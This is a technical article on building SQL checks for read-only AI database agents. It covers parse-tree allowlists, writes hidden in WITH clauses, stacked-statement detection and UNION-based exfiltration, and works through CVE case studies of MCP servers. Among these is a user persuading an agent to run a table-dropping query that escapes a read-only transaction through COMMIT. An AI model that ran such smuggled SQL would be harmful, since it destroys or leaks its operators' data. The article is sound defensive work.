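Without a template, the check needs rules that hold for any query. The most useful rule for a read-only agent is a statement allowlist, which names the types of statement that may run. sqldbagent, a Python tool for giving agents access to databases, applies one in this order:

1. Parse the query in the dialect of the database that will run it.
2. Refuse the query if the parser reports an error.
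3. Refuse it unless it contains exactly one statement.
4. Read the type of the root, the node at the top of the tree, and refuse the query unless that type is a read.
5. Visit every node below the root and refuse the query if any of them is a forbidden operation, such as a write.

The dialect matters because the same text can have a different parse tree in each one. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) gives the example `3 * 2 || '7'`. In MySQL, `||` means OR, so the result is true. In PostgreSQL and SQLite, it joins text, but PostgreSQL multiplies first and gets 67, while SQLite joins first and gets 81. This expression puts no rows at risk, but a checker that misreads an expression can also misread a statement.

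Skipping step 2 and passing unparseable queries to the database is unsafe, because a parser also fails on valid SQL that uses a feature missing from its grammar. The database will reject invalid SQL, but it would run these valid queries even though nobody had checked them. nexus-shield, a security library written in Rust, gives any query that it can't parse the maximum risk score.

In step 4, an allowlist is much shorter than a denylist. A denylist for PostgreSQL would need CREATE, ALTER, DROP, TRUNCATE, GRANT, COPY and dozens more. The allowlist for a read-only agent needs only SELECT and the operations that combine SELECTs. These operations need their own entries because the root of a UNION query is usually a Union node, with the two SELECTs beneath it.

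Some agents have to write to the database. For them, sqldbagent has a writable mode that permits INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and MERGE but still blocks DROP, TRUNCATE and changes to permissions. An administrator must enable this mode.

### Writes inside reads

Step 5 is necessary because a statement can write even though its root is a read. PostgreSQL lets a query begin with a WITH clause, which defines a temporary result and gives it a name. The clause normally contains a SELECT, but it may also contain a DELETE:

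```
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019 RETURNING order_id
)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone
```

This deletes the 2019 orders and reports how many there were. Programmers use the form legitimately, for example to move old rows into an archive table. The tree shows the problem:

```
Select
├─ with
│  └─ gone
│     └─ Delete
│        ├─ Table orders
│        ├─ where: year = 2019
│        └─ returning: order_id
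├─ columns: count(*)
└─ from: gone
```

When a SELECT query contains a DELETE in its WITH clause, a check that looks only at the root of the syntax tree finds a Select and allows the query. PostgreSQL runs the whole DELETE even if the outer SELECT uses none of the rows it returns, so a LIMIT at the end of the query doesn't reduce the number of rows deleted.

The first word of a query also doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. SQL Server and PostgreSQL both allow a DELETE to follow a WITH clause that contains only a harmless SELECT. The query then starts with WITH, but the root of its parse tree is Delete.

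SELECT INTO is harder to notice because the tree contains no second statement. In PostgreSQL and SQL Server, this creates a table and fills it:

```
SELECT * INTO customers_copy FROM customers
```

In the parse tree for a SELECT INTO statement, the root is a Select with one unusual child, the INTO part. The statement leaves the original data unchanged, but it creates a new table that may have looser permissions than the old one, and a read-only agent should not create tables. nexus-shield looks for this child in each Select it examines. SqlAugur, an MCP server for Microsoft's SQL Server, also has a rule against SELECT INTO.

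On its own, EXPLAIN shows how the database would carry out a statement without running it, which helps people find out why a query is slow. With ANALYZE added, PostgreSQL runs the statement to measure it, so `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019` returns a table of timings and also deletes the rows.

A team that adds EXPLAIN to its allowlist so its agent can tune slow queries has to check the statement inside the EXPLAIN as strictly as if it stood alone. SqlAugur instead provides query plans through a separate tool that accepts only SELECT queries.

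The following pseudocode covers all three cases:

```
READS = { Select, Union, Intersect, Except }

check(sql, dialect):
    statements = parse(sql, dialect)
    if the parser reported an error:          refuse
    if there is not exactly one statement:    refuse

    root = the one statement
    if type(root) is not in READS:            refuse

    for each node in the tree:
        if node is a statement
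           and type(node) is not in READS:    refuse
        if node is an INTO clause:            refuse
        if node is text left unparsed:        refuse

    allow
```

It applies the allowlist to inner statements as well as to the root. PostgreSQL has accepted MERGE inside a WITH clause since version 17, and a denylist that named only INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE would miss it. EXPLAIN isn't in the allowlist, so this version refuses every EXPLAIN statement.

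A query that passes can still do harm by reading a table that the agent isn't allowed to see or by calling a function that writes data. Both cases need their own rules. The tree contains a function's name but no information about what the function does.

### A missing WHERE is a missing child

A keyword scan can't match a WHERE to its DELETE, but in the tree each condition belongs to a particular statement. `DELETE FROM orders` gives this:

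```
Delete
├─ Table orders
└─ where: none
```

An agent with permission to write then needs one more rule in the loop:

```
if type(node) is Delete or Update
   and node has no where child:               refuse
```

The rule has to look for a WHERE clause on the statement itself and ignore any in nested queries. An UPDATE can calculate its new values with a SELECT in brackets, but a WHERE clause inside that SELECT limits only the inner query. If the UPDATE has no WHERE clause of its own, it will still change every row.

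A WHERE clause that is always true passes this rule. nexus-shield looks for two such conditions: a comparison of a value with itself, such as `1 = 1`, and an OR with a side that is obviously true. But it allows only SELECT queries, including those with no WHERE, which return the same rows as those with an always-true WHERE. The check therefore prevents very little when an agent writes the whole query. It makes sense for a web form, where an always-true condition is a sign of tampering.

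No list of patterns will be complete. Buehrer and colleagues point out that `'greg' LIKE '%gr%'` is always true but contains no equals sign. An earlier tool by Wassermann and Su used automated reasoning to try to determine whether a condition could ever be false. Buehrer and colleagues thought it missed simple cases without mathematical operators. They gave up on detecting always-true conditions because a template made it unnecessary.

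With moderate effort, the checker can evaluate any part of the condition that mentions no column, and treat the WHERE clause as missing if the whole condition comes out true. This catches both `1 = 1` and the LIKE example. It doesn't catch `WHERE year > 1900`, which is true of every order in the shop but isn't a tautology. Detecting that requires access to the data, which a static check doesn't have.

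For a DELETE or an UPDATE, defining acceptable conditions is safer than listing dangerous ones. A strict rule could require a comparison between the table's key and a fixed value, as in `WHERE order_id = 1041`, with any further conditions joined by AND. Such a statement can affect at most one row. The rule would also refuse a legitimate clean-up of orders from 2019, so a person would have to approve it, or the program could first count the matching rows and stop if there are too many.

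### Which parser to use

All of this depends on the parser, and the available ones differ a great deal.

sqlparse is a popular Python library that doesn't validate SQL. It splits the text into tokens and groups them into a rough tree, whether or not the result is a legal query. This is handy for tidying up the layout of a half-written query, but it removes step 2 of the check, because there is no parse error to act on. An and colleagues call it unreliable even for rewriting queries.

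Apache Superset, a web application for exploring databases and drawing charts, came to need more than sqlparse could provide. One development version of its code uses sqlparse for some jobs and sqlglot, a stricter parser, for others. It finds table names with sqlglot because, according to a comment in the code, sqlglot is better at catching edge cases. The developers also had to patch sqlparse's rule for quoted strings to handle backslashes, which SQL dialects treat differently and which can also cause errors in literal stripping.

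sqlglot is a Python parser for more than 30 dialects, and sqldbagent is built on it. It produces the same kinds of node for every dialect, so one set of rules can serve several databases. An and colleagues put its parser at over 20,000 lines of code, with often more than 1,000 further lines for each new dialect.

A checker must account for the commands that sqlglot doesn't analyse in some dialects. sqlglot keeps the first word of such a command and stores the rest as plain text in a node called Command. The parse succeeds, but a search of the tree for Delete nodes will miss any deletion in that text. sqldbagent rejects any query that contains a Command, which is the better choice for an agent. Superset can't be so strict because its users type statements like `SHOW COLUMNS FROM customers`, so it puts the word SELECT in front of the stored text and parses the result to find the table names.

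The calling program also has to specify the SQL dialect for sqlglot. Superset does this with a table that maps 28 database engine names to sqlglot dialects. Another 20 engines have only question marks in the table, and for most of those sqlglot uses its general grammar. Some of the mappings are approximate, and Superset treats CockroachDB, SAP HANA, Netezza and Vertica as PostgreSQL. The developers found no Python parser for Kusto, a Microsoft product with its own query language, and Superset logs a warning that it won't enforce table permissions there.

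The alternative is to use the database's own parser. Halfond and Orso recommended this in 2005 because the query is then parsed the same way in the check and in the database. For PostgreSQL, the libpg_query library packages the parser from the server's source code for use in other programs, and pglast makes it available in Python. The parser's version should match the server's, because the grammar changes a little with each major release.

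SqlAugur uses Microsoft's official parser for SQL Server. It permits one SELECT statement per query and rejects references to linked servers. Its developer says that parsing blocks tricks with comments, strings and encodings that defeat keyword filters. This claim is plausible for this design, but the developer gives no test results.

| Parser | Dialects | SQL that it doesn't understand | Use in a check |
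|---|---|---|---|
| sqlparse | SQL in general | Builds a rough tree anyway | Tokens only |
| sqlglot | More than 30 | Reports an error, or stores the text in a Command node | Good, if the check refuses Command |
| libpg_query | PostgreSQL | Reports an error | Best for PostgreSQL |
| Microsoft's T-SQL parser | SQL Server | Reports an error | Best for SQL Server |

### How often parsers fail

An and colleagues measured how well parsers handle different SQL dialects. They took 9,051 SELECT queries from the test suites of eight database products. Each parser turned every query into a tree, printed the tree as SQL, and then parsed and printed that output again. A parser passed if the printed SQL matched the original query. For sqlglot and pglast, which normalize the text on the first pass, only the two printed versions had to match.

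| Queries from | pglast (PostgreSQL's parser) | sqlglot, general mode | sqlglot, matching dialect | SQLFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 100% | 86.67% | 87.99% | 96.88% |
| MySQL | 76.42% | 86.91% | 97.40% | 99.39% |
| ClickHouse | 47.00% | 68.61% | 94.00% | 94.67% |
| CockroachDB | 69.98% | 70.93% | no such mode | 95.06% |
| SurrealDB | 32.76% | 38.46% | no such mode | 91.55% |

The PostgreSQL parser's perfect score on PostgreSQL queries means little, because the researchers had already removed the ones it couldn't read. Nearly all of sqlglot's failures were parse errors, so a checker built on it and set to the PostgreSQL dialect would have refused about 12% of these PostgreSQL queries. Everyday queries, such as those about orders, should parse much more reliably, because test suites are full of rare features and the researchers used sqlglot 25.22.0, which is no longer recent.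 Treating CockroachDB as PostgreSQL looks risky, because PostgreSQL's own parser failed on three in ten CockroachDB queries.

A parse error is safe if the checker rejects any query it can't parse, and the agent can try again with simpler SQL. An incorrect parse tree is worse, and testing whether the parser prints the original text back can't reliably detect one. A parser that treats a column as a function still passes if it prints the same text.

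### Using a language model to parse

SQLFlex, in the last column of the table, is the system that An and colleagues built. It tries to parse any dialect without a separate grammar for each, by combining an ordinary parser with a language model, GPT-4.1. The ordinary parser knows only the 1992 SQL standard, which nearly every database supports. One of the researchers' examples is a SQL Server query:

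```
SELECT TOP 10 * FROM Sales
WHERE (tot / 2) !< 8 AND year < 2025
OPTION (FAST 10)
```

The 1992 grammar has no `TOP`, `!<` (which means "not less than") or `OPTION` clause, so the ordinary parser fails. SQLFlex then uses the model to split the query into clauses and passes each one to the ordinary parser. If a clause also fails, the model splits it further, in this case into `TOP 10` and `*`.

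Conditions need another method because they can nest to any depth, and the model gets the nesting wrong. SQLFlex keeps the operators it recognizes, in this case AND and `<`, and replaces everything between them with placeholders so that the ordinary parser can build a tree. The model then handles only the replaced pieces that the parser still can't read, such as the one containing `!<`.

After every cut, a program checks the model's answer. The answer must keep every character of the input in the same order, and a piece can't be both a plain value and an operation. If a check fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair its answer. If all of them fail, SQLFlex leaves the piece unparsed.

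On the researchers' own measure, SQLFlex handled an average of 96.37% of queries (a geometric mean over the eight products), compared with 38.39% for the 1992 grammar alone and 46.48% for a version in which the model wrote the whole tree. The researchers also used SQLFlex to build a linter, which resembles a static check because it searches queries for bad habits. On 1,916 SQL Server queries, the linter scored 98.14% on a combined measure of false alarms and misses (the F1 score), compared with 98.24% for SQLFluff, a linter with a hand-written grammar for that dialect.

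The results are weaker for a security check. On the PostgreSQL queries, SQLFlex's table names matched those from PostgreSQL's own parser in 94.86% of cases, compared with 79.37% for sqlglot. But most of sqlglot's failures were reported errors, which a checker can act on. SQLFlex's mistakes included wrong trees that looked fine. In one, it treated `int2 '2'`, which converts a string to a number, as a column. An and colleagues describe the approach as best-effort and leave correctness-critical uses to future work. They tested only SELECT and CREATE TABLE, so there are no figures for DELETE or UPDATE.

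It is also slow. A query took 3.67 seconds on average, and 6.39 seconds when the model was needed, while Buehrer and colleagues' method took a few milliseconds on a machine from the early 2000s. One artificial query required 94 calls to the model.

The more basic objection is that SQLFlex puts the query into a language model's prompt, where text planted in the query's strings could mislead the model. The queries in the evaluation came from test suites, existing datasets and a bug-finding tool, so the results don't measure this risk. A team whose database has no good parser would probably do better to accept only the plain SELECTs that an ordinary grammar covers, and have the agent rewrite any other query.

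## How are several statements in one query detected?

The pseudocode for a read-only check rejects any query that doesn't contain exactly one statement. Three MCP servers with published flaws let a second statement through, although one of them had no static check.

### Whether a second statement runs

Whether a database runs the DROP in `SELECT name FROM customers; DROP TABLE orders` depends on the product, how the driver sends the text, and sometimes an option the programmer set when opening the connection.

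PostgreSQL's *Overview* describes two ways to send a query. In the simple query protocol, the driver sends a string of text, and the server parses and runs it immediately. In the extended query protocol, the driver first sends the text, which the server parses into a prepared statement, a parsed query whose parameter values have not been filled in. The driver then sends any values, followed by a request to run the query. Drivers normally use the extended protocol for parameterised queries.

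The simple protocol accepts several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, the server checks the grammar of the whole string before running any of it, so a misspelled keyword in the last statement prevents any of them from running. The statements normally form one transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or undoes together. A COMMIT in the middle of the string makes the earlier changes permanent, and any statements after it run in a new transaction.

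A prepared statement can hold only one statement. If the text contains two, PostgreSQL refuses it with the error "cannot insert multiple commands into a prepared statement", which a programmer reported in *BUG #17235*. The reason the manual gives for this limit is to avoid complicating the protocol, not to improve security. In Samokhin and Lane's *It looks like transaction, but it isn't transaction*, Tom Lane says that PostgreSQL's developers have at least discussed a similar limit for the simple protocol, partly as a defence against SQL injection. The simple protocol still accepts several statements in the current version, 18.

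The limit applies to each prepared statement separately. *BUG #17565* points out that a driver may send two in a row, as the Npgsql driver does when it starts up. A driver could therefore split a string at its semicolons and send each piece as its own prepared statement. A team that relies on the limit should test it by sending two harmless SELECTs in one string.

MySQL has the safer default. According to *Multiple Statement Execution Support*, part of the guide to MySQL's C library, the server treats the text as a single statement unless the program turns on the CLIENT_MULTI_STATEMENTS option, either when it connects or later. The option has no effect on prepared statements, which always hold one statement.

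SQL Server runs batches. A batch is all the SQL that a program sends at once, and it can contain many statements. Parameterised queries can contain several too, so they don't provide the protection that they do in PostgreSQL and MySQL. SQL Server also makes the semicolon optional after most statements. Microsoft says that a future version will require it, but MSSQLTips calls such announcements "quite uncertain" and expects that a sudden change would break a lot of existing code. For now, SQL Server reads this line as two statements:

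```
SELECT name FROM customers DROP TABLE orders
```

| How the program sends the SQL | Statements in one string | Semicolon between them |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, simple query protocol | Any number | Required |
| PostgreSQL, prepared statement | One | |
| MySQL, default settings | One | |
| MySQL, CLIENT_MULTI_STATEMENTS on | Any number | Required |
| MySQL, prepared statement | One | |
| SQL Server, batch | Any number | Usually optional |

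A program should limit the connection to one statement per query where it can. The database then counts the statements with its own parser, which avoids discrepancies between two parsers. A static check is still useful on SQL Server, which has no such limit, and in case a programmer later changes the connection settings.

### Three ways to count statements

The crudest detector searches the text for a semicolon and refuses the query if it finds one.

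A better one splits the query into tokens and counts the groups between semicolons. The tokenizer has already identified strings, quoted names and comments, so only semicolons in code count as separators:

```
count = 0
inside = false

for each token, ignoring comments:
    if token is ";":
        inside = false
    else if not inside:
        count = count + 1
        inside = true

refuse unless count is 1
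```

The third detector parses the whole text and counts the top-level statements in the result. Five queries show how the three detectors differ. The first four are in PostgreSQL's dialect, and the fifth is the SQL Server line above.

```
1.  SELECT name FROM customers;

2.  SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE note = 'Ring twice; use side door'

3.  CREATE PROCEDURE tidy() LANGUAGE sql
    BEGIN ATOMIC
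      DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2018;
      DELETE FROM orders WHERE year = 2019;
    END

4.  SELECT name FROM customers; -- monthly list
    DROP TABLE orders
```

| Query | Real count | Semicolon search | Token count | Parser count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trailing semicolon | 1 | Refuses: false alarm | Allows | Allows |
| 2. Semicolon in a string | 1 | Refuses: false alarm | Allows | Allows |
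| 3. Procedure body | 1 | Refuses: false alarm | Refuses: false alarm | Allows |
| 4. Second statement after a comment | 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 5. No semicolon (SQL Server) | 2 | Allows: miss | Allows: miss | Refuses |

The false alarm on the trailing semicolon matters most in practice, because models often end their SQL with a semicolon. A checker can delete a final semicolon before it searches, but a comment after the semicolon brings the false alarm back. The token count avoids the false alarm in both cases, because it starts a new statement only if another token of code follows the semicolon.

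The fourth query is easy if the checker correctly identifies where the comment ends. A faulty comment remover that deletes everything from `--` to the end of the text, instead of the end of the line, would also delete the DROP. The token count and the parser would then find one statement in the remaining text and allow the query. The semicolon search would still refuse it, because the semicolon comes before the comment.

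In the procedure, the semicolons separate statements inside a body that PostgreSQL stores and runs later. The token count finds three groups: the one that starts with CREATE, the second DELETE, and END. This mistake does no harm with a read-only agent, which shouldn't create procedures anyway. For an agent that maintains the database, the checker needs a parser with a grammar for procedure bodies. Some parsers split the text at semicolon tokens before they apply the grammar, so they make the same mistake.

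If the programmer instead writes the body as a dollar-quoted string, the string is a single token, so counting tokens and parsing both give one statement.

On SQL Server, only the parser gives the right answer for the fifth query. DROP is a reserved word, so it can't be a table alias. The parser therefore ends the SELECT after `customers` and treats DROP as the start of a new statement.

A checker that uses sqlglot should call `parse`, which returns a list of statements, and check the length of the list. The function `parse_one` returns only the first statement's tree, so a checker that uses it on a stacked query gets a clean Select and misses a DROP that follows it.

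### The reference PostgreSQL server

The best-documented failure involves a server that didn't count the statements in a query. In November 2024, Anthropic published a small Model Context Protocol server for PostgreSQL as an example for developers. Its `query` tool was advertised as giving read-only access to a database.

The server had no static check. It relied on a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL itself refuses any write. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) sets out what the server did with each query:

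1. It took a connection from a pool, a set of open connections that a program reuses.
2. It started a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's SQL to the database.
4. It passed the resulting rows back to the agent.
5. It rolled back the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

This design was reasonable because PostgreSQL can tell more reliably than any outside checker whether a statement writes to a table. It would have rejected the DELETE inside a WITH clause that gets past a simple check. When Datadog's researchers sent a DROP statement on its own, the database returned an error and dropped nothing.

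The design had a gap because the server's programmers assumed that the agent's text would be one query, but the driver sent it through the simple query protocol, which accepts several statements. The read-only rule lasted only as long as the transaction, and any SQL inside the transaction could end it with a COMMIT. PostgreSQL ran a COMMIT and then a write, which was no longer restricted. When the server tried to roll back, the transaction no longer existed, and PostgreSQL only gave a warning.

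In Datadog's example, a chatbot user tells the agent that a query is needed to prepare for a migration and asks it to run the query unchanged. The query deletes every table. Datadog calls the flaw SQL injection, which is debatable for a tool that is supposed to accept any SQL. The attack does resemble injection in that its COMMIT ends the transaction early, just as a quotation mark in a search box ends a string early.

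The patch changed a few lines to give the query a name, which makes the driver send it as a prepared statement, so PostgreSQL rejects any text that contains more than one statement. It also closed the database session after each query instead of returning the connection to the pool. An agent can still end the transaction by sending COMMIT by itself, but the program then closes the session before the agent can use it again.

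| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases version 0.1.0 with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports it through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the earlier report, reports it again and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries, which has its own version of the server, receives the patch and releases a fix the same day |
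| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the server |
| 10 July 2025 | The official package is deprecated by this date |

Anthropic took six months to fix the source code after the first report, and people who install the ready-made package never got the fix. The ecosyste.ms package page *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* still lists version 0.6.2, which Datadog found unpatched, as the latest release.

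People kept installing the server. In August 2025 Datadog counted 21,000 downloads a week from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and 1,000 a week of the Docker version. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* later listed 61,057 a week. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, reports 100,059 downloads in November 2025 and 312,391 in a month about five months later, or roughly 70,000 a week. He sells a competing product, but his figure is close to Socket's.

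Download counts don't measure the number of users, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. Pauly attributes many of the downloads to demonstrations, automated tests and new projects. Nobody has published a count of how many copies are connected to an important database. His explanation for the growth is plausible: the install command still works, old tutorials still recommend it, and the warning against using the server is in an archive that new users have little reason to visit.

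Some replacements check the SQL before running it. Socket's *postgres-mcp-hardened* page describes one, by a single maintainer, that inspects the parsed query and refuses writes.

### Checks for SELECT at the start

Many developers add a check, and the obvious one is whether the query begins with SELECT. This prefix check takes one line of code. It rejects a plain DROP or DELETE, but also some harmless queries, such as those that begin with WITH or a comment.

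It led to a flaw in ExecuteAutomation's database server for agents, which Liran Tal examined. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59333 in a public catalogue of security flaws. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source flaws, shows that the server's `read_query` tool trimmed spaces from both ends of the query, converted it to lower case, and accepted it if it started with "select". The tool then passed the entire string to the same kind of PostgreSQL driver that Anthropic's server used, so a second statement would run too.

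The advisory rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10. In its main demonstration, Tal stopped another user's query with a single SELECT that called one of PostgreSQL's administrative functions. Counting statements would therefore have fixed only part of the flaw, and the rest requires rules about functions.

Tal recommended no longer relying on the prefix, refusing chained statements, restricting the tool to permitted tables, and giving the database account narrow permissions. The advisory lists version 1.1.0 as the last affected version but does not list a fixed version. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025), the flaw affects only the npm package and not other distributions of the server.

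ProxySQL made a similar mistake with a longer check. It is a program that sits between applications and their databases, mostly MySQL, and in March 2026 ProxySQL launched an edition with AI tools, starting at version 4.0.6. One of the tools, `run_sql_readonly`, was supposed to run only reads. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, describes how it checked a query:

1. Convert the whole text to capitals.
2. Refuse it if it contains any item on a list of dangerous words and phrases.
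3. Accept it if it starts with a permitted keyword, such as SELECT.

The list meant to catch a dangerous second statement left out SET (which changes settings), KILL (which ends another user's connection), and MySQL's command for renaming a table. MySQL would still have refused the second statement by default, but ProxySQL's programmers had turned on CLIENT_MULTI_STATEMENTS for the connection.

Sawicki sent a harmless SELECT followed by a command to rename a table. The tool reported success and returned only the result of the SELECT, but when he checked the database directly, the table had been renamed. Anyone reading the agent's conversation would have seen an ordinary query and answer. He got the same result with the official packages for 4.0.6, 4.0.7 and 4.0.8.

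To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed network access to the tool, and the AI features had to be on. The damage depended on what ProxySQL's database account could do. Sawicki argues that these conditions don't excuse the flaw, because the administrator had given callers a tool that was supposed to be read-only but could write.

He recommends fixing both causes by turning off the multi-statement option for this tool and replacing the word list with a parser that checks every statement. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) shows that ProxySQL's fix changed the functions that check queries and the one that sets up connections, so it probably addressed both causes.

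It is less clear when users got the fix. The fixed version is 3.0.9 in the CVE record but 4.0.9 in Sawicki's post, and ProxySQL never released 4.0.9 that summer. Cannao (2026), in *Announcing ProxySQL 3.0.9 and 3.1.9*, wrote on 5 June that the AI edition needed more testing and would not be part of that release. The next AI edition was 4.0.10, on 31 July. Cannao (2026), in *Announcing ProxySQL 3.0.10, 3.1.10, and 4.0.10*, doesn't mention the flaw but says that all three editions come from the same source code, so 4.0.10 should include the fix. Users of the AI edition therefore had no fixed release for six weeks after the CVE became public on 19 June. They could turn off the AI tools, require a password for them, or connect through a read-only database account.

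### What a query leaves in a shared connection

A read-only account would have stopped the worst of these attacks. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a bulletin about a different server, calls a role with minimal privileges the strongest control. But a role doesn't restrict everything a second statement can do, because some commands change the database session instead of the data.

Datadog's researchers showed this with PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout`, which limits how long a query may run before the server cancels it. Any user can change it for their own session, however limited their role. Anthropic's server would normally have undone the change when it rolled back the transaction, but a COMMIT placed before the change made it persist. The connection then went back into the pool with a limit of one millisecond, so another user's query on that connection would fail if it took longer.

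The pool discarded a connection after ten seconds without use, so the problem would soon go away on a quiet system. On a busy system, the connection might never be idle that long, and queries would keep failing at random for users who had not caused the problem.

Other leftover settings can cause worse problems than errors. PostgreSQL's `search_path` determines which schema (a named group of tables) the server searches when a query refers to a table only as `orders`. If an earlier query has changed it, a later one can pass a static check and then read a different table with the same name. An administrator can also make read-only transactions the default for a role, but the user can switch that off because it is also a session setting. An ordinary user can't, however, grant themselves write permissions.

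MySQL returns a separate result for each statement, and according to its guide, programs should read them all. ProxySQL's tool read only the first and returned the connection to the pool, so the next query on that connection failed with the error "Commands out of sync". Sawicki used that error as further evidence that the second statement had run.

Refusing stacked statements prevents both problems, but a program that shares connections should also reset them between queries in case the check misses a stacked statement. The patch for Anthropic's server does this by closing the session. PostgreSQL's DISCARD ALL command resets a session without closing it. Opening a new connection for every query would slow down a busy website, but an agent usually spends far longer waiting for the model to write the SQL.

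## How can a check recognise data theft through UNION?

A query that steals data through UNION is a single statement and changes nothing, so it passes both the limit on the number of statements and the read-only rule. To catch it, a check has to identify which tables and columns the query reads.

### What UNION does

UNION combines the rows from two SELECTs into one result. According to PostgreSQL's manual, both SELECTs must return the same number of columns, and the columns in each position must have compatible types, so a date can't share a column with a name. UNION removes duplicate rows, while UNION ALL keeps them.

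The earlier example of UNION-based exfiltration meets both conditions:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers
UNION
SELECT name, password_hash FROM staff
```

With one customer and one employee, the result might be:

| name | email |
|---|---|
| Susan Hill | susan@example.com |
| Tom Reed | 9a3f07c2... |

Packt's *The PostgreSQL UNION* explains that the column names usually come from the first SELECT, so Tom's password hash appears under the heading `email`. A filter that searched the results for a column called `password_hash` would miss it.

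### Why attackers on websites need UNION

An attacker on a website can't change which table the original query reads. In the shop's customer search, the programmer has already written the query as far as `WHERE name = '`, and the attacker controls only what comes after that. But a UNION goes at the end of a query, so the attacker can use one to add a second SELECT, which can read any table the website's database account can read.

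The second SELECT has to match a first one that the attacker can't see. Hunt, in *Everything you wanted to know about SQL*, describes guessing the number of columns until something works. PentesterLab's *Union-Based SQL Injection* describes a more orderly method of sorting the results by the first column, then the second, and so on until the database returns an error. In PortSwigger's *Lab*, a training exercise, the student then tries text in each column in turn to find one that accepts it.

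UNION is therefore a good warning sign on a website, because customers don't type SQL into a name search and an attacker's failed guesses leave errors in the logs.

### Why the word tells little about an agent's query

An agent writes the whole query, so an attacker who can steer it doesn't need UNION. The agent can write `SELECT name, password_hash FROM staff` directly, or reach the same table through a join or a subquery. It also doesn't have to guess the number of columns, because its prompt usually describes the tables.

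Honest reports also use UNION. This one lists sales by year and adds a row with the grand total:

```
SELECT year, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY year
UNION ALL
SELECT NULL, SUM(amount) FROM orders
```

Some teams may still prefer to block every UNION, which takes one line in a keyword scan. The alternative is a source check, which compares the tables and columns a query reads with a list of permitted ones.

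| Query | Block every UNION | Check the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by year with a grand total | Refuses: false alarm | Allows |
| Customers UNION staff | Refuses | Refuses |
| Plain SELECT from staff | Allows: miss | Refuses |
| Staff in a join or subquery | Allows: miss | Refuses |

The source check is harder to build and run because it needs a parser, an up-to-date description of the tables, and somebody to maintain the list. Blocking UNION prevents some legitimate reports, although the agent can often run two queries and combine the results itself.

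Blocking UNION makes sense for a checker that can't analyse the second SELECT. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes a system that enforces column rules while the model writes the query. It supports only basic SQL, without UNION or WITH, and refuses everything else.

Splunk's *SQL Injection* describes a tool that asks a language model to judge each query. The tool's danger signs include UNION only when a query uses it to reach unauthorised tables. This is the right distinction, but the model can't apply it reliably unless the team tells it which tables are authorised.

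### Tracing a query to its tables

The shop's allowlist names the permitted columns of each permitted table:

```
orders:     order_id, customer_id, year, amount, note
customers:  customer_id, name, email
```

Here is another query that joins customer names to password hashes, this time with some temporary names in the way:

```
WITH contacts AS (
  SELECT * FROM staff
)
SELECT c.name FROM customers AS c
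UNION
SELECT t.password_hash FROM contacts AS t
```

The parser produces this tree:

```
Union
├─ with
│  └─ contacts
│     └─ Select
│        ├─ columns: *
│        └─ from: Table staff
├─ first branch: Select
│  ├─ columns: c.name
│  └─ from: Table customers, alias c
└─ second branch: Select
   ├─ columns: t.password_hash
   └─ from: contacts, alias t
```

The checker visits every Select in the tree, including those inside WITH clauses and subqueries, and follows these steps:

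1. List everything that the Select reads from, and note the aliases (the short names that AS introduces).
2. If a source is a WITH name or a subquery, follow it to the Select that defines it.
3. Replace each star with the table's full list of columns from the schema, the description of the database's tables.
4. Match each column to its table. A bare `name` could belong to any table in the FROM clause, so this step needs the schema too.
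5. Refuse the query if a table or column is missing from the allowlist, or if the checker can't tell where a column comes from.

| Part of the query | Source after tracing | Columns read | On the allowlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WITH clause | `staff` | `staff_id`, `name`, `password_hash` | No |
| First branch | `c` is `customers` | `name` | Yes |
| Second branch | `t` is `contacts`, which is `staff` | `password_hash` | No |

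The checker rejects the query for reading `staff`. If the checker had examined only the first branch, it would have found a harmless list of customers.

A WITH clause named `customers` can read from `staff`, so the checker has to examine the clause's definition. A WITH name also applies only within the query it belongs to, so a checker that ignores the name everywhere could overlook a real table of the same name elsewhere in the statement.

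The same steps catch a query with no UNION at all:

```
SELECT t.name, t.email
FROM (SELECT name, password_hash AS email FROM staff) AS t
```

Here `t` leads to the inner Select, `t.email` leads to `staff.password_hash`, and the checker refuses the query for the same reason as before.

*ProxQL*, a small Python library built on sqlglot, applies a table allowlist to subqueries, WITH clauses and joins. The allowlist is optional, and without it the read-only mode accepts a SELECT from any table. The allowlist also works on whole tables, so it can't permit employees' names while protecting their password hashes.

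### Which columns count as read

A query can reveal a column's values without returning them. Suppose the shop lets its agent read `staff.name` but not `staff.password_hash`. A query for the names of employees whose hash begins with 9 returns only names, but enough queries like this would recover the whole hash. The checker therefore has to check the columns used in conditions, joins and sorting as well as those returned. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with sqlglot to work out which permissions a query needs.

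It also has to list tables separately from columns, because `SELECT count(*) FROM staff` reads a table without taking a value from any particular column.

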